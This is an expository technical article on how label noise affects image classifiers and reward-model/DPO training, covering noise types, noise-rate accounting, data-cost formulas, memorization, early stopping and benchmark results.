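# How much label noise degrades supervised and reward-model training

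## What is label noise, and how is its damage measured?

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "truck" for a photograph, "positive" for a film review, or a record of which of two chatbot replies someone preferred. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, so each wrong label pulls it toward a wrong answer. Some wrong labels come from tired or untrained people, and others come from shortcuts such as using the words around a web image as its label.

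The noise rate, ε, is the share of labels that are wrong. Datasets with the same ε can degrade a model by very different amounts, depending on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Kinds of noise

Researchers usually describe label noise with a noise transition matrix, whose entry T(i, j) is the probability that an example of true class i is labeled j. In symmetric noise, all wrong labels are equally likely. With K classes and an error rate of ε, an example keeps its correct label with probability 1 − ε and gets each of the K − 1 wrong labels with probability ε/(K − 1). For example, the image dataset CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so at ε = 18% a picture of a truck has an 82% chance of being labeled "truck" and a 2% chance of getting each wrong label. This noise is random because nothing in the picture predicts the error.

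Class-dependent noise makes some mistakes more likely than others. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the example of a dog, which is more likely to be mislabeled "cat" than "fish". In the strictest version, confusable-pair noise, all the errors for a class go to one other class. For example, 30% of trucks might be labeled "automobile" and none "frog". In content-dependent noise, the chance of an error also depends on the individual example. A blurred truck seen head-on may often be labeled a car, while a sharp side view almost never is. Class-dependent and content-dependent noise are both systematic, because a model can learn to predict the errors.

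Someone may also mislabel examples on purpose, which the same survey calls a label-flipping attack. A seller who marks only his own advertisements as "not spam" barely changes ε, but the filter learns to let those advertisements through.

Human errors mix these types. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid three workers to label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The workers confused trucks and automobiles roughly 25–30% of the time and mistook animals mostly for other animals, while their remaining errors were spread thinly over all classes. Statistical tests showed that the errors also depended on the individual image, so even a perfect matrix of class-to-class error rates leaves out part of the pattern.

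### Why the same percentage can mean different things

An experimenter who wants "50% noise" can make it in several ways. Suppose there are 1,000 correctly labeled images in ten classes:

| Recipe | Training examples | Correct labels left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip half the labels to a different class | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Replace half the labels with a random draw from all ten classes | 1,000 | 550 | 45% |
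| Add one randomly labeled example for each clean one | 2,000 | 1,100 | 45% |

Researchers add label noise either by flipping labels to a different class or by replacing them with a class drawn uniformly at random, which is sometimes the correct one. Replacing a share r of the labels in a dataset with K classes therefore gives a true noise rate of r(K − 1)/K, which is only half of r for two classes. Shin, Ha and colleagues (2020) flip labels in *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?*. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) replace them in *DivideMix* and report results for flipping separately.

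At extreme noise rates, whether labels are flipped to a wrong class or redrawn at random from all classes determines whether learning is possible at all. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at "98% noise". The paper describes the noise as flipping, but by its formula an observed label is correct with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or about 12%, against roughly 10% for each wrong class, so the correct label is still the most common. If 98% of labels were actually flipped, the correct label would be the least common, at 2% against almost 11% for each wrong class.

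Adding noisy examples is a different kind of experiment because it keeps all the clean ones. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added up to 100 randomly labeled examples for each clean one. At the maximum, about 11 labels in 101 are correct, compared with 10.1 by chance. Corrupting a fixed dataset to the same noise rate would instead replace nearly nine tenths of its correct labels with wrong ones.

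### Preference labels

Helpfulness has no answer key, so chatbot developers collect preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, with the better response labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A label is wrong only when it marks the worse response as chosen, so ε is the probability that the two labels are swapped. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes a real pair in which the prompt asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one," and the rejected one is a paragraph of sensible advice. In another of its pairs, the responses are two clarifying questions about a running routine, so alike that either could be chosen. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) imitates this second situation with content-dependent noise, which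 flips pairs more often when their two responses have similar scores.

A reward model is trained on such pairs to score responses. It is usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Reinforcement learning then trains another language model, the policy, to produce new responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point.

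The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that A wins is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a preference probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*). This loss is only 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and it grows steadily as the response falls behind, reaching 2.13 when it trails by two.

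Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It keeps the same loss but computes the score from the policy itself. A response's implicit reward is β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β is a constant that controls how strongly training keeps the policy near π₀. The reward is positive when the response is more likely under π than under π₀. If β = 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, their implicit rewards differ by 0.69, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chosen response a two-thirds chance of being preferred.

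### How often real labels are wrong

The survey by Song and colleagues puts the share of wrong labels in image training sets at 8.0% to 38.5%. This share depends as much on how the labels are collected as on who supplies them. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Wei and colleagues, a single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. Taking a majority vote of three workers cut the error rate to 9%, while choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three had given one raised it to 40%.

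Test sets contain label errors too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets, then showed each flagged example to five workers. They confirmed errors in 0.15% of MNIST (handwritten digits), 5.8% of the ImageNet validation set (photographs in 1,000 classes) and an estimated 10% of QuickDraw (doodles). These are lower bounds, since nobody checked the examples the software didn't flag.

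*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) has since doubled the estimated error rate for ImageNet. Trained annotators checked all 50,000 validation images and found about 12% of the labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from several classes, so the choice of a single label is partly a convention. Error rates can be much higher in specialist text data. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the items it checked from two datasets that pair English sentences with formal logic.

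Preference labels are wrong more often than most image labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the usual range at 20–40% and collected these rates from earlier work:

| Source of the preference | Dataset | Noise rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench (questions for chatbots) | 19–37 |
| Language model judging by written principles | MT-Bench | 15–34 |
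| Same | TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 22 |
| Same | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 22–36 |
| Same | Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | about 28–30 |
| Same | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | just over 41 |
| Reward model | TL;DR | 21.3–27 |
| Reward model | SHP (ranked Reddit answers) | 26.3 |
| Reward model | WebGPT (answers to factual questions) | 34.8 |
| Reward model | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 35.5–36.8 |

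The rows for language models and reward models mostly measure disagreement with human choices. Some of those choices are mistakes, so human error accounts for part of each figure.

Estimates of label noise can differ widely even for one dataset, such as HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues that the AI company Anthropic released and many later experiments use. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the data and found that the models' averaged scores disagreed with the label for about 25% of pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) also reports 25%, but it uses the same approach, so it adds little independent support. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 39% for HH-RLHF, 48% for SHP and 6% for UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model.

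The two high figures are doubtful. They count labels flagged by the program Cleanlab, and when Northcutt and colleagues had people check flags of this kind, only 51% on average were errors. The SHP figure is also inconsistent with the table above. If 48% of its labels were random errors, no model could match more than about 52% of new labels, yet a reward model matched about 74%. The discrepancy probably arises because Pan and colleagues treat each response separately (their 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs), and it is hard to tell whether a response was preferred without seeing the alternative. About 25% seems a more reasonable estimate for HH-RLHF, though it also comes from models rather than people.

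Two annotators can disagree without either making an error, because they may want different things from a reply. Agreement rates can still give a rough sense of how common errors are. Shen and colleagues cite 73% agreement between annotators on general instructions. If every disagreement came from independent errors, each annotator would be wrong on about 16% of pairs. Any real differences in taste would make that error rate lower. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that individual annotators also gave inconsistent scores to similar items in two widely used datasets.

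An experiment's stated noise rate can differ from the true rate because the data may already contain errors. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps the chosen and rejected responses in up to 30% of pairs, in addition to any existing errors. If a share ε₀ of pairs was wrong to begin with and the experimenter swaps a share s at random, the true rate becomes ε₀(1 − s) + s(1 − ε₀), since swapping a wrong pair corrects it. If 25% of pairs were already wrong, the true rate is 40% when the stated rate is 30%, and 25% when the stated rate is zero.

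### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the model's answer matches the label. For reward models, the equivalent is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. The reward margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, also shows how large the difference is. In DPO, the scores are the implicit rewards, and Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, count an error whenever the margin is zero or negative.

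Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives one response a 70% chance of winning in each of a set of pairs, that response should win in 70% of them. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual frequency. If the chosen response always comes first in the preference data, every prediction above 50% is correct by construction. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by entering each pair in both orders.

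The usual measure for a trained policy is the win rate, the share of prompts on which its response beats that of a comparison model, often the one it started from. A win rate of 50% against the starting model means training brought no improvement. The judge may be a person, another language model or a reward model. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* compared GPT-5's judgments with those of three people on 100 test samples and found the results consistent.

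Every measure that relies on test labels suffers when those labels are wrong. With two possible answers, a true accuracy a and a share η of wrong test labels, the measured accuracy is

(1 − η)a + η(1 − a).

The first term counts correct answers with correct labels, and the second counts wrong answers that happen to match wrong labels. When η is 25%, a true accuracy of 80% is measured as 65%. Noisy test labels also multiply differences in accuracy by 1 − 2η, which is one half in this case. If noisy training lowers a model's true accuracy from 80% to 70%, its measured accuracy falls only from 65% to 60%.

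The formula assumes that wrong test labels are independent of the model's own mistakes. When training and test labels come from the same process, a model can learn that process's errors and be marked correct for repeating them. Northcutt and colleagues found this with mislabeled ImageNet images, where larger networks matched the original labels better than small ones did but matched the corrected labels worse. Volkov and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On single-class images whose old label was right, EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, scores 97% and the general-purpose GPT-5.4 scores 81%. On those whose old label was wrong, EVA-02 scores 36% and GPT-5.4 scores 46%. Over the whole set, the new labels raise GPT-5.4's score by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by 0.05, although part of any gain comes from more lenient scoring, which accepts any of the objects in a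 picture.

Label errors in preference benchmarks lower good models' scores in the same way. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) found that aligned models disagreed with the label on 73–83% of the HH-RLHF test pairs with confirmed errors, and each disagreement counted as a failure.

One way to avoid this problem is to define a model's labels as correct. Gao and colleagues trained a large "gold" reward model on human preferences, treated its rankings as correct, flipped some of the resulting labels, and used the same model to judge the results. The noise rate is then known, and the test labels are correct by definition. But the gold model learned from imperfect human choices, so people would not always endorse the labels that count as correct in such an experiment.

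## Why can a model learn from labels that are often wrong?

A classifier can learn from wrong labels because it predicts the most common label among similar training examples, and random errors rarely change which label is most common. Suppose a ten-class dataset contains 1,000 similar pictures of trucks and has 60% symmetric noise. About 400 of the pictures keep the label "truck", and each of the nine wrong labels appears on about 67. A model that learns these proportions still predicts "truck" every time.

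### The limit for random errors

Under symmetric noise, the correct label is the most common one as long as 1 − ε exceeds ε/(K − 1), which means

ε < (K − 1)/K.

The limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for the thousand classes of ImageNet. At the limit, all labels are equally likely, so they carry no information about the picture.

The argument also covers ambiguous inputs. If a blurred picture shows a truck with probability p, the probability that its noisy label is "truck" is

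q = ε/(K − 1) + (1 − Kε/(K − 1)) · p.

Noise pulls the class probabilities closer together. Below the limit, though, the factor in front of p is positive, so the classes stay in the same order and the one with the highest p also has the highest q.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a formal version of this. If the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K, then as the training set grows without limit, the classifier's error rate approaches the lowest that any classifier could reach with clean labels. This requires neither correcting for the noise nor knowing ε.

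The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, that the noise is symmetric, and that the classifier is L1-consistent, meaning that its estimates of the label probabilities converge to the true ones as data accumulates. Mathematicians have proved L1-consistency for some neural networks, including some with more weights than training examples, but only with particular choices of starting weights, step size and training length. Ordinary training does not guarantee it. Priebe and colleagues did not enforce consistency in their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and accuracy still fell only slowly until the noise rate came close to 90%.

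### What noise costs in data

With two-way labels, the cost of noise at a given dataset size is easy to calculate. Write the labels as +1 and −1. A random flip reverses the true label y with probability ε, so the average noisy label is

(1 − ε) · y + ε · (−y) = (1 − 2ε) · y.

At 20% noise, examples whose true label is +1 have an average label of 0.6, and the training signal shrinks to 0.6 times its strength with clean labels. Under the logistic loss, which is standard for two-way classifiers and reward models, a model that starts at 50–50 gets an average push toward the right answer of 1/2 from clean labels and (1 − 2ε)/2 from noisy ones, where ε is the noise rate. Noise also lowers the target, since the loss is smallest when the model gives the right answer a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1.

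Noise in training labels, like noise in test labels, shrinks the gap in error between two models to 1 − 2ε times its true size, but the better model still fits the noisy labels better on average. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) traces this result to Angluin and Laird (1988).

Smaller differences take more data to detect. The random variation in an average of n labels falls as 1/√n, so a signal weakened by the factor 1 − 2ε takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect as reliably. This makes n noisy labels about as informative as n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones.

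| Noise rate | Signal left (1 − 2ε) | Multiple of data needed | Clean labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6,400 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 | 400 |

The number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label rises slowly at first and then steeply, quadrupling between error rates of 30% and 40%. The error rate in HH-RLHF is roughly estimated at 25%, where it would take four noisy preference pairs to match one clean pair if the errors were random.

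*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) values a noisy label by the share of a clean label's information that it carries. Its formula gives somewhat higher multiples for the four noise rates in the table: 1.9, 3.6, 8.4 and 34.

The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² also appears in formal guarantees. Suppose a learner has N candidate classifiers, one of which is perfect, and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels. Diochnos proves that its true error is below a, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of labels is at least

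2 ln(2N/δ) / (a²(1 − 2ε)²).

The proof uses the same shrinking of differences. If a classifier has a true error of at least a, the fraction of labels it disagrees with is, on average, at least a(1 − 2ε) higher than the perfect classifier's. The learner avoids all such classifiers if it has enough data to measure every candidate's disagreement to within half that gap.

The nearest-neighbor classifier takes a majority vote among the k most similar training examples. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) splits its excess error into two parts, one from chance variation among the votes and one from differences between neighbors. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the first part by 1/(1 − 2ε)² and leaves the second unchanged. For large datasets, with the best k in each case and smoothly varying class probabilities, noisy data therefore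 needs exactly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many examples to match clean data.

Neural networks can come close to following the same rule. Rolnick and colleagues added α randomly labeled examples for each clean one, which shrank the signal by the factor 1/(1 + α). The rule then requires (1 + α)² times as much data in total, and so 1 + α times as many clean labels. It predicts that going from α = 10 to α = 50 should require 4.6 times as many clean labels. On MNIST, the number needed for 90% accuracy rose about fivefold, from about 2,000 to about 10,000.

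Rolnick and colleagues also suggest that the averaging happens within each batch of examples the network uses to update its weights. The weight changes from random labels roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches made their networks more robust to label noise, and when they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as noise increased.

### Where the rule breaks down

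The multiple of 1/(1 − 2ε)² assumes that the clean signal is weak, as when 55% of people prefer one of two similar replies. Clean labels then vary almost as much as noisy ones do. If the classes are cleanly separable, clean labels for similar inputs never disagree, so all the variation comes from noise. One clean label is then enough to identify what a group of near-identical pictures shows. At 20% noise, a majority vote needs 13 labels to be right 99% of the time, far more than the table's multiple of 2.8 implies.

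For separable classes, the multiple of data that noisy labels require can also grow as the accuracy target becomes stricter. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and Kane (2023) studied two classes separated by a flat boundary with a gap on either side in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*. With clean labels, the data needed to reach an error of *a* grows as 1/*a*. Random flips leave that growth rate unchanged in principle, but they proved that two broad families of fast algorithms need data growing as 1/*a*², so halving the target error doubles the multiple for those algorithms.

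Even so, label noise often does little noticeable damage when classes are separable. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, far more than a network needs to tell most digits apart, so the network can still learn them when noise multiplies the number of examples it needs.

When there is too little data, the labels a model sees may not reflect the average signal. With three similar examples at 30% noise, the majority label is wrong 22% of the time. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks needed a critical number of clean labels to train successfully, and that performance leveled off quickly above it. Near such a threshold, losing a small share of the effective data can greatly reduce accuracy, while the same loss well above it has almost no effect.

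Some models also keep some extra error under random noise, however much data they get. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points and uses the estimated class sizes to place a straight boundary between them. In one example from Cannings and colleagues, 10% of the points belong to the rarer class. Flipping 30% of the labels makes that class look like 34% of the data and distorts the estimated clouds. By their formula, the error settles at 8.6%, compared with 7.0% for the best possible classifier.

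More data does not make up for label errors that follow a pattern, because those errors do not average out. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, on images of tissue samples, labels from an image-and-text model stopped helping once about 100 expert labels were available. With more expert labels than that, adding the model's labels lowered accuracy.

### Memorizing wrong labels

The averaging argument depends on the model giving similar examples the same answer. A large neural network can instead fit each label separately, including the wrong ones.

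In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label with a random one. On CIFAR-10, a small version of the image network Inception matched 100% of the random training labels and scored 9.8% on the test set, which is chance level. Trained on true labels with the same settings, it scored about 86% on the test set. On ImageNet, a larger version matched 95.2% of almost 1.3 million random labels. Adding dropout and weight decay, two standard methods of limiting overfitting, only reduced this to 91.2%. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

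Memorization on this scale does not require a very large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any set of labels for n examples of d numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, and the Inception network they used had 1.6 million.

These results undermined a textbook explanation, that models do well on new data because they are too simple to fit noise. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book-length account of deep learning theory, argues that networks can still generalize, but that the range of labelings an architecture can fit is too crude a measure to explain why.

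Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random ones. A simpler classifier illustrates why memorization can lower accuracy so much. A classifier that copies the label of the single most similar training example also copies wrong labels, so with well-separated classes and noise rate ε, its accuracy is about 1 − ε. A majority vote over many neighbors could be almost perfect at the same noise rate.

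### Learning the pattern first

During training, networks often start by learning something like the majority label for similar examples, then memorize individual labels, including wrong ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out examples peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the noise. Meanwhile, the networks' decision boundaries became more intricate, so a tiny change to the pixels could alter the prediction for many more images. Of the methods they tried, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, best slowed memorization without hurting performance on real data.

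Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured the same sequence more closely. They trained a small network on MNIST ten times at each noise rate, changing each corrupted label to a wrong class.

| Noise rate | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% |
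| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% |

After five epochs, the network predicted the true class for 83–96% of the mislabeled training images. It began memorizing at around epoch 10, and by the end of training it reproduced 96–98% of the wrong labels. The final accuracies were close to the 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% that copying the nearest label would give.

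Baygorrea and Gomes also made every label wrong, which puts the noise rate above the 90% limit. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, below the 10% expected from random guessing, because an image could now have any label except its true class.

Liu and colleagues put forward the usual explanation for this order in 2020. Early in training, the gradients from correctly labeled examples of a class point in similar directions, while those from random errors point in many directions and partly cancel. Once the network has learned the pattern, the correctly labeled examples have little loss and produce only small gradients. The mislabeled examples then have the largest losses and dominate the updates.

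*Planning to Learn* (2026) measures this shift directly on MNIST at 30% noise. The probability that the network assigned to the wrong labels dipped early in training and then rose until the end. The paper also tests a loss that puts little emphasis on examples the network is unlikely to fit in the remaining training time. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, this loss improved accuracy over the standard loss by 3.3 points at 10% noise and 7.3 points at 50%.

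### Stopping early

Early stopping means keeping the version of the model from the point where held-out accuracy peaks. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs, it raised accuracy by about 31 points at 40% noise and by almost nothing with clean labels. Waiting for the training loss to level off is a poor substitute, because the loss keeps falling while the network memorizes the training labels. In their noisy runs, stopping at that plateau or at the final epoch left accuracy at least 12 points below the peak.

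The held-out labels can be noisy too. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that if symmetric noise affects all examples at the same rate ε, a model's error on noisy labels is ε plus its true error multiplied by 1 − Kε/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. Both errors therefore reach their minimum at the same time. At 40% noise with ten classes, a 31-point fall in true accuracy would appear as a 17-point fall in accuracy on the noisy labels, which is easy to see in a reasonably large held-out set.

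Mathematical guarantees for early stopping cover much lower noise rates than these experiments do. Priebe and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak for networks with one hidden layer. With K classes, the proof holds only up to a noise rate of 1/(4(K − 1)), which is less than 3% for ten classes.

Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, but recent work has found exceptions. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic problems memorized wrong labels faster than they fitted correct ones in the first epochs, as did a three-layer network on MNIST. These networks computed each update from the whole dataset instead of a small batch, and the paper's explanation is that each wrong label then affected the update more than each correct one. Stopping early in such a case could leave a network that has memorized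 the errors without learning the pattern.

Memorizing wrong labels is not always harmful. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on four-digit addition with some wrong sums first learned to add and then memorized the wrong sums, but still ended with near-perfect accuracy on new problems. A likely reason is that a model can store a wrong sum as an exception tied to the exact digits, whereas an image network that memorizes a wrong label also changes its answer for similar pictures.

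Pretrained models also tend to learn the pattern before they memorize wrong labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reviews a 2022 study by Tänzer and colleagues, who trained the language model BERT to find names in text with noisy labels. They identified three phases: fitting, settling and memorization. The paper also describes a 2024 study in which Kim and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods at noise rates of 20–60%. Methods that train only a small set of weights, such as low-rank adapters, were generally more robust than updating the whole model. Kim and colleagues attributed this to the smaller methods' limited capacity to memorize.

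## How much random noise do image classifiers tolerate?

Image classifiers can learn from data in which 80% to 90% of the labels are wrong, provided the errors are random and plenty of correct labels remain. When wrong labels replace correct ones in a dataset of fixed size, accuracy falls at much lower noise levels. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped, an ordinary network's accuracy peaks at about 80% during training and drops to about 65% by the end.

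### Adding random labels to clean data

The best-known evidence of high tolerance dates from 2017, when Rolnick and colleagues diluted three image datasets with α randomly labeled examples for each clean one. Some random labels are right by chance, so with K classes the share of wrong labels is α(K − 1)/(K(1 + α)). These are the results at the highest noise level for each dataset, measured on clean test labels:

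| Dataset | α | Share of labels wrong | Best network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | 4-layer convolutional network | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 101-layer ResNet | about 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 18-layer ResNet | about 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes, so the ImageNet figure is based on a more lenient standard than the other two.

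At α = 100, the MNIST training set contained all 60,000 clean digits and six million randomly labeled ones. Under the previous section's rule that noise multiplies the number of clean labels needed by 1 + α, this mixture would be about as useful as 600 clean digits. The 91% accuracy is therefore less surprising than it seems from the 89% noise rate alone.

Noise on this scale makes data collection expensive because the training set must be much larger. The number of examples needed for 90% accuracy on MNIST, including those with random labels, grew from 22,000 at 10 random labels per clean label (α = 10) to 510,000 at 50 (α = 50). Rolnick and colleagues also found that clean labels always did better than the same number of noisy ones.

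They produced the noise by reusing the clean images, so at α = 100 each digit appeared 101 times. A network can't memorize conflicting labels for the same picture, which might make this test easier than a realistic one. To check, they trained a network on 2,500 clean digits and took the randomly labeled examples from the rest of MNIST. Accuracy was almost the same, but the rest of MNIST only has enough images for α = 23, so the check doesn't reach the most extreme setting.

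Larger networks tolerated label noise better. At α = 100 on MNIST, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached about 40% accuracy, while the convolutional network reached 91%. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer ResNet lost accuracy more slowly than convolutional networks with four or six layers.

The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, also mattered. These experiments used batches of 128 examples, which contain about 12 clean examples at α = 10 and only one or two at α = 100. Rolnick and colleagues describe this as a smaller effective batch size. Small batches usually call for a lower learning rate, so the researchers tried four rates at every noise level and kept the best result. The best rate generally fell as noise rose, and in a separate CIFAR-10 test, training at the rate that worked best on clean labels became unstable once they added noise. Someone who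 keeps the settings chosen for clean data may get lower accuracy than the table shows.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise that favored some wrong labels over others. They started with uniform noise at α = 20, where the right digit gets about 14% of the labels and each wrong digit gets 9.5%, and gradually skewed the errors toward particular wrong digits until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until just before that point. Results were similar whether the favored wrong digits were the ones the network most often confused with the right one, the ones it least often confused with it, or chosen at random, although the random choice did slightly more harm.

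This is a mild kind of systematic noise, because the right label remained the most common one for every class until the tie. The experiment doesn't cover deliberate mislabeling or errors concentrated on particular kinds of images within a class.

Wrong labels did less harm when they were attached to irrelevant pictures. Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labeled images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, to the CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy fell about half as much as with randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images. Adding pictures of pure static had no noticeable effect. Images collected from the web often include pictures that belong to none of the intended classes, and this result suggests that those do less harm than mislabeled pictures from the intended classes.

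### Corrupting a fixed dataset

Most experiments instead corrupt labels in a dataset of fixed size. Flipping 80% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels leaves 10,000 correct. This is statistically equivalent to mixing about 5,600 clean images with eight times as many randomly labeled ones. The α = 10 experiment had a slightly higher noise rate but nine times as many clean images.

*BadLabel* (2023) reports typical results for an 18-layer ResNet trained on flipped labels with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. The best-epoch figure is the highest test accuracy during training, and the last-epoch figure is the average test accuracy over the final ten epochs.

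| Noise rate | CIFAR-10, best epoch | CIFAR-10, last epochs | CIFAR-100, best epoch | CIFAR-100, last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2% | 82.6% | 61.4% | 61.2% |
| 40% | 79.9% | 64.8% | 51.2% | 46.3% |
| 60% | 69.8% | 41.4% | 38.8% | 27.0% |
| 80% | 43.0% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 9.3% |

At 80% noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 43% at the best epoch, about half what Rolnick and colleagues' ResNet scored with a similar share of wrong labels. Their network was much deeper, which may explain part of the gap. They also concluded that losing correct examples does more damage than adding wrong ones.

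Even 20% noise substantially lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) reports 77.1% accuracy for the same type of network trained on clean labels, about 16 points higher than the best epoch at 20% noise.

The gap in accuracy between the best and last epochs comes mostly from memorization. On CIFAR-10, it grows from 3 points at 20% noise to 28 points at 60%. Last-epoch accuracy is close to 1 − ε, where ε is the noise rate, as in Baygorrea and Gomes's runs on MNIST. A classifier would get that accuracy by copying the label of the nearest training example.

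Papers that report only one of the two figures can therefore give very different impressions of the same training run. The best-epoch figure is somewhat optimistic, because finding that epoch requires clean test labels. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, chose the epoch using held-out labels that were as noisy as the training labels. Their 34-layer ResNet got 87.0%, 81.9%, 74.1% and 53.8% on CIFAR-10 at the four noise rates. These results are at least as good as the best-epoch column, which fits the earlier proof that noisy held-out labels can be used to decide when to stop. Part of the advantage at 80% may come from milder noise, since their description suggests they drew new labels at random from all classes, including the correct one.

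That choice explains one large discrepancy between published results. Li and colleagues, who also redrew labels at random, report a best-epoch accuracy of 62.9% on CIFAR-10 at "80% noise", compared with 43.0% in the table. With ten classes, a random draw is right 10% of the time, so redrawing 80% of the labels makes only 72% of them wrong. At their "90% noise", 81% of the labels are wrong, and accuracy is 42.7% at the best epoch and 16.8% at the end, almost the same as the table's figures for 80%. On CIFAR-100, a random draw is right only 1% of the time, and the two papers' results for 80% noise are within half a point of each other.

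The difficulty of the task matters as much as the noise rate. In Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments, raising the noise from 20% to 80% lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 86.2% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and from 58.7% to 18.1% on CIFAR-100.

The theoretical limit on random noise, which is 99% for 100 classes, doesn't explain the poor results on CIFAR-100. At 80% noise, 100 of the 500 training images in each class keep the right label, while each wrong label appears on only about four. The right label is still about 25 times as common as any wrong one, but 100 correct examples per class are few for a network trained from scratch.

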